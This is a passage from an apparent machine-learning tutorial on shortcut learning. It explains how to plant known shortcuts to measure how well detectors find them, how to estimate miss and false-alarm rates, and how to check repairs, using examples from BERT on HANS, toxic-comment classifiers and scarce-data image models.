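How often any of these tests fails depends on the table and the model. A developer can estimate this by planting a known shortcut and checking whether the test finds it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Table2Image*, give a protocol for tables, which they use to compare how well different models resist shortcuts. It adds one column

s = a · h / (C − 1)

where C is the number of classes, numbered from 0. In training rows, h equals the label with probability ρ and is otherwise a random wrong label. In test rows, h is a random class, so the column looks the same but no longer predicts anything. The protocol varies ρ from 0.60 to 1.00 and the scale a from 0.5 to 2. With two classes, a ρ of 0.60 gives a weak hint and a ρ of 1.00 gives away the answer.

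To imitate a placeholder, the lender could overwrite the loan size with a code in 40% of the defaulters' rows and 10% of the others. It also needs control tables with the same number of codes placed at random. Without them, a detector that only flags unusual values would look as good as one that finds shortcuts.

Before counting misses, the lender has to confirm that each model learned the planted shortcut. One of the five audio models did not, and a detector that finds no shortcut in such a model hasn't missed anything. The switching test from the 2022 study can check this. But that study left out networks with switching rates between 10% and 85%, which rely on the shortcut only partly, and a detector may do worse on them. Planting shortcuts of several strengths shows where the detector starts to fail.

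Suppose the lender trains 20 models with planted shortcuts, and 16 of them learn the shortcut. The detector flags 12 of these 16, so it misses 25%. It also flags three of 20 control models, a false-alarm rate of 15%. If ten of the 100 columns in the real table are shortcuts that the model uses, the detector should flag 7.5 of them on average, along with 13.5 of the other 90. Only about 36% of the columns it flags would be shortcuts the model uses. This estimate is rough, since three false alarms in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%.

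### Confirming that a repair worked

After a repair, the developers should first repeat the intervention test on the same rows. Suppose the lender fills missing incomes with random draws and retrains the model. It can compare predictions for two versions of each record, one with income missing and one with an income from a similar applicant. The difference in the mean prediction should fall from 0.28 to nearly zero. If it does, but filling in the payslip date as well still lowers the mean prediction by 0.25, the new model relies on the missing payslip date instead of the missing income.

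A successful repair will often lower the score on an ordinary test, because the shortcut was helping there. In the lender's original one-column model, replacing the code with a constant forecast raises the log loss by 0.045 while the code keeps its old meaning, and lowers it by 0.041 once the code loses that meaning. The repair therefore lowers the average log loss only if more than about 52% of future loans come after the change.

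The next test needs cases in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer. For language inference, Ravuru and Srivastava used HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words don't reliably predict the answer. Their best method for BERT paired it with a small model that saw only the shortcuts, so that BERT gained little from learning them again. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on the ordinary test fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points.

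No repair was best on every task. One repair retrained only BERT's last layer, using data in which each combination of pattern and label was equally common. On the toxic comments, it raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 59.0% to 71.8%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. On language inference, it was no better than ordinary training.

A gain in one kind of case can hide a loss in another. On the comments, the team tried a simpler version of the repair that had done best on HANS. With UNMASK's patterns, this version wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned a religion or race than it did with single words, but it missed more of the toxic ones. The test cases should also come from somewhere other than the definitions used for the repair. The team gave less weight to one measure for language inference because that measure sorted examples by negation, which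 the repair had targeted directly.

Such cases are hardest to find when data are scarce. Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods for image models trained on scarce data. The shortcut matched the label in nearly all the training and validation images. The team made two versions of each dataset, one with the exceptions spread evenly across the classes and one with them spread unevenly. Some methods needed to know which images contained the shortcut, so the team ran them twice, once with the correct information and once with SpRAy's output.

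Methods that use explanations generally did better than the two standard alternatives. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered copies of training images in which the shortcut no longer matches the label. SpRAy, a method for finding shortcuts, struggled when the shortcut was complex or the exceptions were very rare, which limits the methods that depend on its results. Explanations may therefore be more useful for correcting a known shortcut than for discovering one.

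The shortage of exceptions also made choosing between repairs and tuning their settings unreliable. If the shortcut matches the label in 98% of 200 validation cases, only the four exceptions show whether a repair worked. For a model that is right on 70% of such cases, accuracy measured on four of them has a standard error of 23 percentage points, compared with about five on 100. A hospital or lender may therefore gain more from collecting exceptions than from trying another repair.
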